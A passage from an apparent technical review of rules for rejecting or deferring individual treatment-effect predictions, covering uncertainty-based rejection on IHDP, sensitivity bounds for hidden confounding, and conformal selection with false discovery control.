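A fair comparison requires every rule to reject the same share of the test set. One reviewer of the 2020 paper understood the published curves as comparisons at the same number of withheld cases. But Jesson and colleagues set their thresholds on the training data, so the rules could have rejected different shares of the shifted test set.

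For example, an uncertainty threshold that rejects half of the training children might reject 50% of the married mothers' children in the test set and 80% of the others. If the two groups were the same size, it would reject 65% of the test set. A propensity rule that gave both groups similar scores would still reject about 50% of the test set.

In that case, the figures of 1.3 and 2.3 would overstate the advantage of the uncertainty rule. If the rule kept 35% of the children with a root PEHE of 1.3, the rejected 65% would account for 89% of the squared error, which is a weaker ranking than one in which the rejected 50% account for 84%. The weaker ranking would still be much better than chance, so unequal rejection rates alone probably don't explain the result. The problem should also be smaller on ACIC 2016, where the training and test populations are the same.

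The same reviewer asked how a user should choose a threshold, since in practice "one will have to pick a threshold and stick with it". The curves don't determine which threshold to choose, because they include no penalty for rejection. Jesson and colleagues replied that the choice depends on the domain.

### Why adding noise made little difference

Another reviewer had noticed that predictive and epistemic uncertainty gave similar results. Equal noise would produce this similarity, and the noise in IHDP has the same variance for every child. *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effect with Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings and U-Statistic Regression* (2021) points out this equal variance and calls it somewhat unrealistic.

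The two rules can differ on IHDP only if the model wrongly estimates that some children's outcomes are noisier than others'. The IHDP result is therefore not evidence that predictive uncertainty would work as well for patients whose blood pressure varies by different amounts.

### A few datasets can dominate the average

In the 2020 results for shifted IHDP, TARNet has a root PEHE of 2.2 ± 0.3 under random rejection. If 0.3 is the standard error over 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation across repetitions is about 9. Since root PEHE can't be negative, such a large spread around a mean of 2.2 implies that most repetitions have small errors and a few have very large ones.

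This is consistent with Curth and van der Schaar's finding that the size of the true effects varies enormously between simulated versions of IHDP. A rule can have the best average result by doing well in the few versions with large effects, even if it does no better than other rules in a typical version.

Suppose that nine repetitions have a root PEHE of 1 under both random and uncertainty rejection, while a tenth has 20 under random rejection and 10 under uncertainty rejection. The averages are 2.9 and 1.9, an apparent improvement of about a third, even though the results differ in only one repetition. A single repetition is less able to distort the average recommendation error rate, because that rate can't exceed 100% in any repetition. Uncertainty rejection also did better on this measure, which makes the overall result more credible.

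### Later tests on IHDP

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used both versions of IHDP to test DUE, their deep kernel model with constraints against feature collapse. Over 1,000 trials, they compared random rejection with rejection by each model's own uncertainty. They did not include a propensity rule, so their results don't show how uncertainty rejection compares with propensity rejection.

| Model | Shifted, 50% rejected at random | Shifted, 50% rejected by uncertainty | Standard, 10% rejected at random | Standard, 10% rejected by uncertainty |
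|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| TARNet with dropout | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder with dropout | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| DKLITE | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| DUE | 1.63 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Every model had a lower root PEHE when it rejected by uncertainty than by propensity. Van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude that DUE outperforms the other models and that its uncertainty is better suited to rejection. The results on standard IHDP support both claims. Uncertainty rejection lowered DUE's root PEHE by 47%, compared with 33% for the ensemble and 31% for TARNet with dropout.

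On shifted IHDP, much of DUE's advantage comes from better estimates, since its root PEHE was already the lowest under random rejection. Rejecting by uncertainty lowered root PEHE by 36% for DUE and by 45% for TARNet with dropout. A larger reduction doesn't prove that a model's uncertainty score is better, because rejecting a few unfamiliar children reduces error more when the model's errors on them are large. But these results also don't show that DUE ranks the children better than dropout does.

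The choice of estimator mattered as much as the choice to reject. On shifted IHDP, DUE had an error of 1.63 under random rejection, which should be about the same as its error with no rejection. BART had an error of 1.8 even after rejecting the half of the children with the most uncertain predictions. On this benchmark, switching from BART to DUE and predicting for everyone could therefore reduce error more than keeping BART and rejecting half of the children.

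After rejection, the ensemble had no clear advantage over dropout, with 1.19 against 1.2 on the shifted data and 0.76 for both on the standard data. In the small-scale experiments, dropout's uncertainty had failed to rise where data were missing, so this result is reassuring. But the children missing from the shifted IHDP training data had covariates partly like those of the children who remained, so dropout could still fail on patients who are much less familiar.

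Van Amersfoort and colleagues took the results for BART, TARNet with dropout and the autoencoder from the 2020 paper but ran the other models themselves, so differences in network design or training could explain part of the gap. Their appendix states that TARNet with dropout used the same layers as DUE, which is hard to reconcile with a result copied from earlier work.

The test sets were also small. Each contained about 75 children (10% of the 747), so rejecting 10% meant removing seven or eight. Running 1,000 trials makes the average more precise, but every trial reuses the same children, so the results can't show how the rules would work on another population.

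### Referring the most uncertain tenth

Zhang and colleagues had earlier used their model, DKLITE, to refer the 10% of people with the most uncertain predictions for further scrutiny. They tested this on IHDP and two other datasets.

| Dataset | People | Measure | Error for everyone | Error after referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 747 | Root PEHE | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Twins | 11,300 | Error against observed differences | 0.293 | 0.292 |
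| Jobs | 3,212 | Policy risk | 0.14 | 0.14 |

These figures are for people outside the training data. On IHDP, referral reduced the error by about 12%. By the same calculation as before, the referred tenth accounted for about 30% of the squared error, so the score ranked the children better than chance. However, another table in the paper lists DKLITE's error without referral as 0.65 instead of 0.60, a discrepancy nearly as large as the improvement from referral.

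Zhang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is especially useful in small datasets, where lack of data causes more of the error. This is plausible, but the result on Twins may also reflect how they measured the error. Twins treats each pair of newborn twins as one child with and without the treatment, so both outcomes are recorded. Zhang and colleagues compared the estimated effect with the difference between the twins' outcomes, which includes individual variation that no covariate explains.

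The outcome is whether the child died within a year, so the difference for each pair can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the true CATE were zero for everyone and exactly one twin died in 9% of pairs, a perfect model would still have a root error of 0.30. An error of 0.293 could therefore be almost entirely noise, in which case referring the people the model lacks data on would barely change it. The test can't show whether DKLITE's CATE estimates improved.

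The Jobs dataset combines a randomised trial of job training with observational data, and its individual effects are unknown. Zhang and colleagues therefore used policy risk, which estimates the loss from following the model's recommendations. This measure changes only when a recommendation changes, so removing people whose predicted effects have large errors does not change it if their recommendations were already right. They also report it to only two decimal places, which could hide a small improvement.

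The tests included neither random rejection nor a propensity rule. Random rejection should leave the error unchanged on average, so its absence matters less. Without a propensity rule, the results don't show whether sending the tenth of cases with the most extreme propensity scores to an expert would have worked as well.

The results for DKLITE also show why error figures from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues report an error of 0.60 on IHDP before referral, while van Amersfoort and colleagues, who ran the published code in their own test, report 1.74 ± 0.53 under random rejection, almost three times as high. Rejecting by uncertainty reduced the error in both tests, by 12% in the original and by 23% in the later one.

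### Rejection on networks

Some datasets record connections between people, such as family ties, doctors' referrals or friendships. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *To Predict or to Reject*, extended uncertainty rejection to such data with a model called GraphDKL. They tested it over ten simulations on data from the social networks BlogCatalog and Flickr. They rejected the same percentage of test cases for every method, so the comparison avoids the problem of unequal rejection rates. They report that GraphDKL performed better than the existing methods.

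Networks make feature collapse more likely. A graph neural network computes a person's features partly by averaging over that person's neighbours. Suppose an 80-year-old has three contacts, all aged 40. A layer that averages the four ages gives 50, so the 80-year-old looks much more like the younger people in the training data. Even if nobody over 60 received the treatment, the model may give a confident estimate of its effect at age 80.

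To prevent this, Wen and colleagues limit how much each layer can stretch distances and then fit a Gaussian process to the resulting features. They prove that two people's features can't be further apart than their original covariates. DUE relies on a lower bound as well as this upper one, and a network that gave everyone the same features would still satisfy the upper bound. The theorem therefore doesn't explain any good results GraphDKL may get in the tests.

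The model also makes the usual assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This assumption is less plausible for connected people than for patients in separate households. If a vaccinated person is less likely to infect a friend, the friend's outcome depends on both of their treatments. The uncertainty score doesn't account for the resulting error, because more data of the same kind would make the model more confident without correcting it.

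### Newer benchmarks

Researchers have also compared propensity scores with uncertainty for deciding which new data to collect. Jesson's thesis reports experiments in which the model starts with few outcomes and selects whose outcomes to obtain next. On a simulated dataset and on 200 runs of IHDP, selecting by epistemic uncertainty led to significantly lower root PEHE than selecting at random or by propensity score. This supports the claim that epistemic uncertainty identifies people about whom the model has more to learn. But it is indirect evidence for rejection, because the person whose outcome would most improve the model isn't always the one whose estimate has the largest error. An outcome from someone who resembles many others can improve the estimates for all of them.

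*Causal-EPIG*, which also studies which data to collect, includes a new shifted version of IHDP that changes both the distribution of the covariates and the formula for the outcomes. In the test data, the treatment effect is three times the product of the child's birth weight and head circumference, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The effect is therefore 3 for a child one standard deviation above average on both, and −3 for a child one above on birth weight and one below on head circumference.

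The training data follow a different formula, so even an unlimited number of similar training records wouldn't reveal the new effects. A rule could reject children with unfamiliar covariates, but it would have no basis for rejecting a child with familiar covariates whose effect had changed. As a test of rejection under covariate shift, this version has the same flaw as the 2020 one, but more severe.

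The 2026 data challenge of the American Causal Inference Conference is closer to a suitable test of rejection methods. *More Treatments More Problems* (2026) describes the task, which was to compare four active treatments with a baseline treatment. For each person, participants had to estimate the effect of every active treatment, with a 95% interval, and name the treatment with the largest effect. They also had to estimate effects for subgroups and for the whole population.

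The challenge requires an answer for every person, so it doesn't test rejection directly. But the width of each interval could serve as a rejection score, and the treatment chosen as best is a recommendation that can be checked. The challenge would also be a harder test for propensity rules. With five treatments, the average probability of receiving any one of them is 20%, compared with 50% when there are two. A cut-off of 10% would reject many people who had a reasonable chance of receiving each treatment. A rule could instead ignore treatments that are clearly inferior for a person, because poor overlap on those doesn't make the best choice uncertain.

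## Rejecting when an unmeasured cause may bias the estimate

All the rules compared so far assume that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with the same profile x, and half of them took a drug. The recovery rate was 60% among the treated patients and 40% among the untreated, so the estimated effect is 0.2.

The drug might still do nothing. Say that half of these patients are robust and always recover, and the other half are frail and never do. The doctors can see who is robust but don't record it, and they give the drug to 60% of the robust patients and 40% of the frail ones. The recorded recovery rates would then be exactly those above.

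| Records | Estimated effect | Standard error | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0 |

With more records, the models agree more closely on 0.2, so a rule based on epistemic variance accepts these patients more readily.

Outcome noise doesn't reveal the problem either. A hidden confounder adds unexplained scatter to the outcomes and can split them into separate clusters. But as Jesson and colleagues note in their 2021 paper, you generally can't tell from the data which part of the scatter comes from confounding.

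### The marginal sensitivity model

Since the data can't show how strong the confounding is, the analyst assumes a limit on it and works out which effects remain possible. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, limits how far a hidden factor can change the odds of treatment. Let e(x) be the ordinary propensity score, and let e(x, y) be the probability of treatment among people with covariates x whose outcome under treatment would be y. The model assumes that

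1/Γ ≤ [e(x, y) / (1 − e(x, y))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

and makes the same assumption for the untreated arm. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the overall odds of treatment are 1, the odds for robust patients are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the odds for frail patients are 0.4/0.6, or 1/1.5. The hidden factor therefore has a Γ of 1.5.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou used this model in 2019 to bound the CATE. With e(x) = 0.5 and Γ = 2, a patient's true probability of treatment lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If a treated patient's probability was 1/3, he represents three similar patients, himself and two who went untreated, so his outcome should have a weight of 3. If his probability was 2/3, the weight is 1.5. In general, the weights lie between 1/(Γe) + 1 − 1/Γ and Γ/e + 1 − Γ.

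The highest possible recovery rate with the drug gives the largest weight to every treated patient who recovered and the smallest to every one who didn't:

(0.6 × 3) / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5) = 0.75

Swapping the weights gives the lowest rate, and the same steps give the bounds for the untreated arm.

| Γ = 2 | Lowest | Without hidden confounding | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
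| Recovery without it | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Effect | −0.14 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The lowest effect is the lowest rate with the drug minus the highest rate without it. In this example, it equals (0.6 − 0.4Γ) / (0.6 + 0.4Γ) for any Γ. It is zero at Γ = 1.5, which is the strength of the confounding in the story of the robust patients, where the drug does nothing.

### Tighter bounds

Some possibilities in these intervals contradict the records. For example, if 75% of all patients would recover with the drug, and doctors gave it to 1/3 of those patients and 2/3 of the others, then about 42% of patients would have taken it, but the records show that 50% did.

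Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*, use bounds that exclude such contradictions. The recovery rate of treated patients on the drug is known, so only the untreated patients' recovery on the drug needs bounds. Its highest possible value is

(1/Γ) × (average treated outcome) + (1 − 1/Γ) × (average of the best 1/(Γ + 1) of treated outcomes)

and the lowest uses the worst outcomes instead. At Γ = 2, the best third of the treated patients all recovered, so the highest value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. The lowest is 0.3. Averaging with the 60% of treated patients who recovered gives a rate between 0.45 and 0.70 for the whole group. The effect then lies between −0.10 and 0.40, which is narrower than before, but the interval still reaches zero at Γ = 1.5.

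For other patients, the tighter bounds can change the advice. Suppose 90% recovered with a drug and 70% without it, and half took it, as before. The estimated effect is also 0.2, but the interval reaches zero at a Γ of about 2 with the looser bounds and only at 3 with the tighter ones. A clinic that allows for a Γ of 2.5 would reject these patients if it used the looser bounds and recommend the drug if it used the tighter ones.

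The B-Learner is a two-stage estimator like those that Melnychuk and colleagues regularize, but it uses noisy stand-ins for the bounds on each past patient's effect instead of for the effect itself. Oprescu and colleagues prove that errors in the estimated cut-off for the best or worst outcomes make the interval too wide on average. In a rejection rule, such errors would cause unnecessary deferrals, which are usually safer than unjustified recommendations.

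### Noise widens the interval, but poor overlap need not

When outcomes follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in both arms, the tighter interval extends on each side of the estimate by

σ × (Γ − 1/Γ) × φ(z)

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point with a share Γ/(Γ + 1) of the distribution below it. The table gives this distance in mmHg for the blood-pressure patients.

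| Γ | Noise of 10 mmHg | Noise of 20 mmHg |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 16.9 |

Unlike the epistemic score, these bounds must include noise, because part of the unexplained scatter may come from a hidden confounder. Patients with unstable blood pressure had a low epistemic score, but their interval is twice as wide as the kidney patients'.

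The formula doesn't include the propensity score or the number of records, so the kidney patients get the same interval as anyone else with noise of 10 mmHg, even though only one of them took the drug. A model that uses bounds on confounding therefore still needs a separate check for lack of data.

### Combining the two kinds of uncertainty

Jesson and colleagues combined the two in 2021 with a method whose code is called Quince. They train an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a full distribution of outcomes. For a chosen Γ, every network gives its own lower and upper bound on the CATE, using the looser form of the bounds. The final interval runs from

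mean of the lower bounds − 2 × their standard deviation

to

mean of the upper bounds + 2 × their standard deviation.

The model defers if the interval contains zero. Patient A from the earlier table has an estimated effect of 10 mmHg with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg. Suppose her outcome noise is 10 mmHg, the networks' bounds also have a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, and the analyst uses the tighter bounds.

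| Γ | Interval (mmHg) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 16 | Recommend |
| 1.5 | 0.8 to 19.2 | Recommend |
| 2 | −1.5 to 21.5 | Defer |

The interval reaches zero at a Γ of about 1.7. The model defers patients B and C at every Γ, as it did without allowing for confounding.

The smallest Γ at which a patient's interval reaches zero can also serve as a rejection score. The model first defers the patients with the lowest values, since weak confounding could reverse their recommendations. The analyst can then compare rules at any rejection rate without choosing one Γ for all patients.

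### The test on IHDP with a hidden confounder

Jesson and colleagues tested this score on a version of IHDP in which they hid the mother's marital status from the models. Unlike the shifted version from 2020, this one kept the children of unmarried mothers in the training data, so marital status could confound the estimates. They gave marital status a non-zero coefficient in every simulation so that it always affected the outcome. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 470 training children and 75 test children.

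| Policy | What the score includes | Error rate as the model defers more |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Disagreement between models | Falls moderately |
| Sensitivity only | Bounds on confounding | Falls |
| Combined | Both | Falls further |
| Kernel method of 2019 | Bounds on confounding | Appears to struggle |

The paper plots the error rates as curves but gives no numbers in the text, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the gains. Jesson and colleagues conclude that both kinds of uncertainty matter on this dataset. They attribute the kernel method's difficulty to the number of covariates.

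The hidden confounder, marital status, was probably weak. The 2021 paper reports an adjusted mutual information of 0.02 between marital status and treatment, where 0 means no association beyond chance and 1 means a perfect match. The 2020 paper reports a log odds ratio of 2.22, but this is more likely to be the odds ratio itself. An odds ratio of 2.22 fits treatment rates of about 24% and 13% in the two marital groups, which would give an adjusted mutual information of about 0.02. A log odds ratio of 2.22 fits rates of about 32% and 5%, which would give about 0.1. If 2.22 is the odds ratio, marital status corresponds to a Γ of about 1.6, ignoring the other covariates.

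The sensitivity score may also have an advantage that has little to do with confounding. The simulated noise in IHDP is the same for every child, so a given Γ widens most intervals by similar amounts, except where marital status strongly affects the outcome. A policy based on this score therefore mostly defers children whose estimated effects are close to zero, where an error of any kind can easily reverse the recommendation. The epistemic policy does not account for how far the estimate is from zero.

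A fairer comparison would include a policy that rejects based on the chance of a wrong sign, calculated from the model's mean and standard deviation with no allowance for confounding. If that policy did as well as the combined one, the benefit would come from ranking by the size of the effect. Neither the 2021 test nor the later one with the B-Learner includes such a policy.

Many of the simulated datasets probably contribute little to the comparison. The simulation sets the average effect in one arm to 4, and Curth and van der Schaar found that effects vary very little in some versions of IHDP. In those versions nearly every child benefits from treatment, so a model that always recommends it is almost always right, and no deferral policy can improve much on that model.

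### The rerun with the B-Learner

Oprescu and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with 400 simulations. They used single networks instead of ensembles because ensembles take a lot of computation. Quince and a B-Learner with neural networks performed best, with very similar curves, and a B-Learner built from random forests did better than the kernel method. The neural B-Learner used the same networks and settings as Quince, so differences in network design don't affect their comparison.

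Tighter bounds therefore brought little or no benefit on this task. This may be because the test depends only on the order in which the model defers children. If tighter bounds raise the Γ at which each child's interval reaches zero but keep the order the same, the error rate at each rejection rate doesn't change. A clinic that uses a fixed Γ could still benefit, because it would defer fewer patients.

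In a separate simulation, Oprescu and colleagues compared each method's estimate of the upper bound with the true bound. B-Learner versions that used random forests in the second stage had lower errors than Quince and the kernel method. The simulation did not test how well the bounds identified wrong recommendations.

More recent work has extended the bounds to other problems. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025), for example, derives them for survival times when some patients leave the study before the event of interest occurs. These bounds would matter to a clinic that wants to know how long a drug extends life, but they don't show whether using them to decide when to defer prevents more errors.

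### Nobody can estimate Γ from the records

The main objection to this approach is that the analyst has to guess Γ. No test on the data can rule out hidden confounding, as Gutman and colleagues stress, so critics can say the method replaces one untestable assumption with another.

One reply is to report the Γ at which the advice changes and let doctors judge whether such strong confounding is plausible. Oprescu and colleagues did something similar when they used survey data on 9,915 people to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, affected financial assets. Earlier studies had often assumed no hidden confounding and found a strong positive effect. At a Γ of about 1.2, most of the lower bounds on the effect were still positive, but at about 1.8 roughly half were negative. A reader who thinks an unrecorded factor, such as an interest in saving, could nearly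 double the odds of working for an employer with such a plan has reason to doubt the estimates for about half of these people.

Analysts can also calibrate Γ against measured covariates, as Hsu and Small proposed in 2013. They remove a covariate from the propensity model, see how far the odds of treatment change, and ask whether an unrecorded factor could matter as much. The result depends heavily on which covariate they remove. Marital status in IHDP suggests a Γ of about 1.6. If the clinic removed kidney disease from its model, and nothing else in the records revealed it, the kidney patients' propensity score would rise from 0.02 to about 0.4, which changes the odds by a factor of 33. Hardly any recommendation would hold at a Γ that large. The analyst therefore needs to identify a specific missing factor and a measured covariate of similar importance.

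Gutman and colleagues suggest a way to find such factors. If the system covers one decision at a definite time, only information the doctors had then can have influenced their choice. The analyst can ask the doctors what they look at and check which of it is missing from the records. This doesn't give a value for Γ, but it narrows the list of possible confounders.

Data from a randomised trial can partly replace the guess. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) uses trials that report outcomes but not participants' covariates to reduce bias in estimates from ordinary records. If a trial in patients like those in the recovery example found that 50% recovered in each arm, the clinic would know that its rates of 60% and 40% were confounded. But a trial average doesn't determine how the bias differs between patients, so estimates for individuals would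 still rely on assumptions.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Jesson and colleagues simulated data with a known Γ and measured how a treatment policy performs when the analyst assumes a different value. The policy leaves a patient untreated unless the interval shows a benefit, so this test, unlike the IHDP test, penalises excessive caution. The figures are squared differences between the policy's average outcome and that of the best policy, multiplied by 100.

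| True Γ | Assumed Γ of 1.6 | Assumed Γ of 2.7 | Assumed Γ of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 2.7 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4.5 | 3.99 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Guessing too low led to a much larger error than guessing too high. Assuming 1.6 when the true value was 4.5 gave an error of 3.99, about ten times the error from the opposite mistake.

This favours a cautious guess for Γ, but the simulation exaggerates the danger of a low guess because the hidden factor moves every patient's odds of treatment to one of the two limits that the true Γ allows. In real records, confounding might be that strong for a few patients and weak for the rest. The comparison would also change if leaving patients untreated did more harm.

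Results were similar with digit images as covariates, but one entry in the table of those results must be wrong. A policy based on assuming too little confounding is listed with a score of −1.98, although lower scores are better and the best possible policy scores −1.41.

### Rejection rates rise with Γ

Raising Γ can only widen the bounds, so the model defers more patients. If Γ has no limit, the untreated patients' recovery rate with the drug could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the treated patients' rate without it. The interval in the recovery example would then run from −0.4 to 0.6. The interval for any other yes-or-no outcome would also have a width of 1 and contain zero, so the model would defer every patient.

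The rejection rate can become very high well before that. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) analysed data in which the lower bounds fell below zero for nearly everyone once Γ reached 1.5, so a policy that treats only people with a positive lower bound treated almost no one. The paper recommends examining results over a range of Γ values.

Gutman and colleagues used Quince with a Γ of only 1.1 in their study of heart-failure patients, and it deferred another 139 patients, about three in ten. If the outcome is roughly normal, confounding of that strength widens the tighter interval by just 8% of the outcome's standard deviation on each side. Most of these 139 patients probably had estimates close to zero or imprecise, so Quince would have deferred many of them even with a Γ of 1.

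### What happens when the interval contains zero

Some systems apply a default treatment when the interval contains zero. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026), which derives bounds for badly measured covariates, recommends withholding treatment unless there is enough evidence of benefit. It shows that when the interval contains zero and the default is applied, a policy with more information about each patient doesn't necessarily do better than one with less. In the recovery example at Γ = 2, withholding the drug would be right if the true effect is −0.10 and wrong if it is 0.40, and we can't tell from the records which is closer to the truth.

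Deferring to a doctor may work better than a default, because the doctor may know the factor missing from the records. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) applies this idea by combining the marginal sensitivity model with a learned routing rule, which sends each case to the algorithm or a human decision-maker, whichever is likely to do better.

If doctors gave the drug more often to robust patients because they had noticed that it harms frail ones, their observations would bias the model's estimate but improve their own decisions. This is a stronger reason to defer to them than a lack of data alone. That reason doesn't apply if the hidden factor is something like a patient's ability to pay, which would still bias the estimate, since richer patients may recover more often anyway, but wouldn't tell the doctor whether the drug works.

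## Rejection rules with error guarantees

A clinic that withholds predictions for the 10% of patients with the highest scores still doesn't know how often the model is wrong about the other 90%. Some newer methods have a proven limit on error. These limits apply to different measures of error, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold in a clinic.

### Conformal intervals for individual effects

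Conformal prediction puts intervals with a known coverage rate around any model's predictions. Suppose the clinic sets aside 99 past patients who took the drug and records how far the model's prediction missed each patient's outcome. If a new patient comes from the same population, her miss is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So an interval that extends by the 90th smallest recorded miss on either side of her prediction contains her outcome at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, but its intervals will be wide.

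Lei and Candès weight each treated case by 1/e(x) to correct for the covariate shift between the arms. In the clinic's records, this weight is 50 for a kidney patient and about 2.4 for anyone else. If the calibration set were 100 non-kidney patients, a new kidney patient would hold 17% of the total weight. That is more than the 10% a 90% interval may miss, so her interval would be infinitely wide and the method would, in effect, decline to predict for her.

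The coverage rate is an average over all patients, which limits its use for rejection. If intervals contain the true effect for 95% of 900 patients and 45% of another 100, overall coverage is 90%. But if a clinic acts only on large predicted effects, and those 100 patients are the ones who have them, more than half of the intervals it relies on miss the true effect.

An interval for an individual effect must also account for outcome noise. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg in each arm, a 90% interval extends about 23 mmHg each way even if the analyst knows the CATE exactly. A clinic that recommended the drug only when the interval excluded zero would reject almost everyone.

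### Selecting patients whose estimates are accurate

Lu, Chi and Zhang (2026), in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions*, limit the error in the CATE itself, and only among the patients for whom the model answers. The clinic chooses a tolerance c, say 3 mmHg, and an estimate counts as reliable if it is less than c from the true CATE. The method, which works with any CATE model, selects which patients receive predictions and rejects the rest. It aims to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected patients whose estimates are unreliable, at or below a chosen level α.

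Because this error is unobservable, the analyst builds a stand-in for each past patient's effect, as in two-stage estimators:

φ = m₁(x) − m₀(x) + t(y − m₁(x))/e(x) − (1 − t)(y − m₀(x))/(1 − e(x))

Here y is the recorded outcome, which the last two terms use to correct the models' predictions. The stand-in is called doubly robust because its average equals the CATE if either the outcome models or the propensity scores are right.

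Suppose a treated patient has a propensity score of 0.5, and the models predict that her blood pressure will fall by 12 mmHg with the drug and 4 without it, so her estimated effect is 8. If her pressure actually fell by 17, her stand-in is 8 + (17 − 12)/0.5 = 18, which is 10 away from the estimate. The estimate may still be exactly right, because an outcome 5 mmHg from its mean is ordinary noise.

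On average, the squared gap between estimate and stand-in is

E[(τ̂(x) − φ)² | x] = A² + V

where A is the true error and V is the variance of the stand-in. If the outcome models are right, V is σ²/e(x) + σ²/(1 − e(x)). With noise of 10 mmHg, it is 400 for a propensity score of 0.5 and about 5,100 for the kidney patients, while the squared tolerance is only 9. A score trained on the raw gaps would therefore mostly rank patients by noise.

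To reduce this problem, Lu and colleagues subtract an estimate V̂ of the variance:

Ǎ = √max((τ̂ − φ)² − ρV̂, 0)

The coefficient ρ, normally between 0 and 1, sets how much of the noise they remove. For the patient above, the squared gap is 100. Subtracting 400 gives −300, so her denoised error is set to zero.

A new patient has no outcome yet, so the analyst trains another model to predict Ǎ from the covariates. Its prediction is the patient's score, and a lower score suggests a more accurate estimate. The analyst fits the outcome, propensity and variance models on one part of the records and the score model on another. A third part, the calibration set, contains n patients not used in training.

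The analyst labels a calibration patient unreliable if Ǎ is at least c. Each new patient then gets a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of unreliable calibration patients with the same or a lower score) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few unreliable patients look as good as this one.

The final step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries across many tests. The analyst sorts the p-values of the m new patients from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, and selects the patients with the k smallest p-values.

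Here is a selection from five new patients with 99 calibration patients and α = 0.2.

| Patient | Unreliable calibration patients scoring as well | p-value | Limit (0.2 × rank / 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| G | 8 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| H | 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| I | 29 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| J | 44 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

H is the last patient whose p-value is within the limit, so the model answers for F, G and H and rejects I and J. It selects G even though her p-value is above her limit. To see why, suppose that 11% of all patients are unreliable and score at least as well as H. The clinic would then expect 5 × 0.11 = 0.55 such patients among five new ones. That is about 18% of the three patients selected, which is less than 20%. If α were 0.1, the limits would halve and only F would qualify.

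The 20% limit applies to the average over many such selections, so anywhere from none to all of the patients in a single selection of three could have unreliable estimates. A selection with no patients counts as having no false discoveries, so a procedure that rejects everyone also meets the limit.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

If the analyst knew which calibration patients were truly unreliable, the false discovery rate would be at most α for any sample size, provided only that the calibration and new patients came from the same population. With labels based on proxies, Lu and colleagues prove a weaker limit of α + mΔ, where m is the number of new patients and Δ is the expected share of calibration patients with the wrong label. For 100 new patients and 1% wrong labels, the limit is α + 1, which is uninformative because a false discovery rate can never exceed 1.

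They also prove that the rate is at most α in the limit of large samples. The proof requires overlap, no hidden confounding, and outcome, propensity and variance models that become accurate as the data grow. But it also takes for granted that each patient's denoised error converges to the true error, which doesn't follow from those conditions. Subtracting V removes the average noise but leaves each patient's own deviation from it. If the patient in the example had a fall of 27 mmHg instead of 17, her squared gap would be 900, and subtracting 400 would leave a denoised error of about 22 mmHg, even if the estimate of 8 were exactly right.

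The table shows how often this produces an unreliable label when the tolerance is 3 mmHg, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, and the propensity score is 0.5. Its values assume that the analyst knows V exactly.

| Noise variance subtracted | Label "unreliable" if the true error is 0 | Label "unreliable" if the true error is 6 mmHg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| 65% | 41% | 43% |
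| 100% | 31% | 33% |

The subtraction greatly reduces the number of unreliable labels but hardly improves their accuracy. Suppose the true error is zero for half of the patients and 6 mmHg for the other half. With full subtraction, about 32% of a large calibration set is labelled unreliable. No p-value can then exceed about 0.32, so with α = 0.35 the procedure selects every new patient, and half of the selected estimates are unreliable. With α = 0.2, it selects almost nobody, and more data would not change either result.

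The labels work much better when the noise is small compared with the tolerance. With noise of 1 mmHg and full subtraction, they would flag about 7% of accurate estimates and 88% of those off by 6 mmHg. A clinic could also compare averages over similar patients. With a propensity score of 0.5 and noise of 10 mmHg, the stand-in averaged over about 180 patients has a standard error of 1.5 mmHg.

Another problem is that Lu and colleagues estimate V by regressing the squared gaps on the covariates. The squared gaps average A² + V, so subtracting this estimate also removes part of the true error. For experiments with several treatments, they avoid this by estimating the outcome noise within each arm.

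### Tests of the selection method

Lu and colleagues compared their score with three others: the same score without noise subtraction, the disagreement within an ensemble, and the width of conformal intervals for the outcomes. In simulations with uneven noise, their method selected more of the reliable patients than the others did, at similar false discovery rates. It still did better when propensity scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 and the noise had occasional extreme values, although it then worked best with ρ at 0.15 instead of 0.65. They report the results only as curves.

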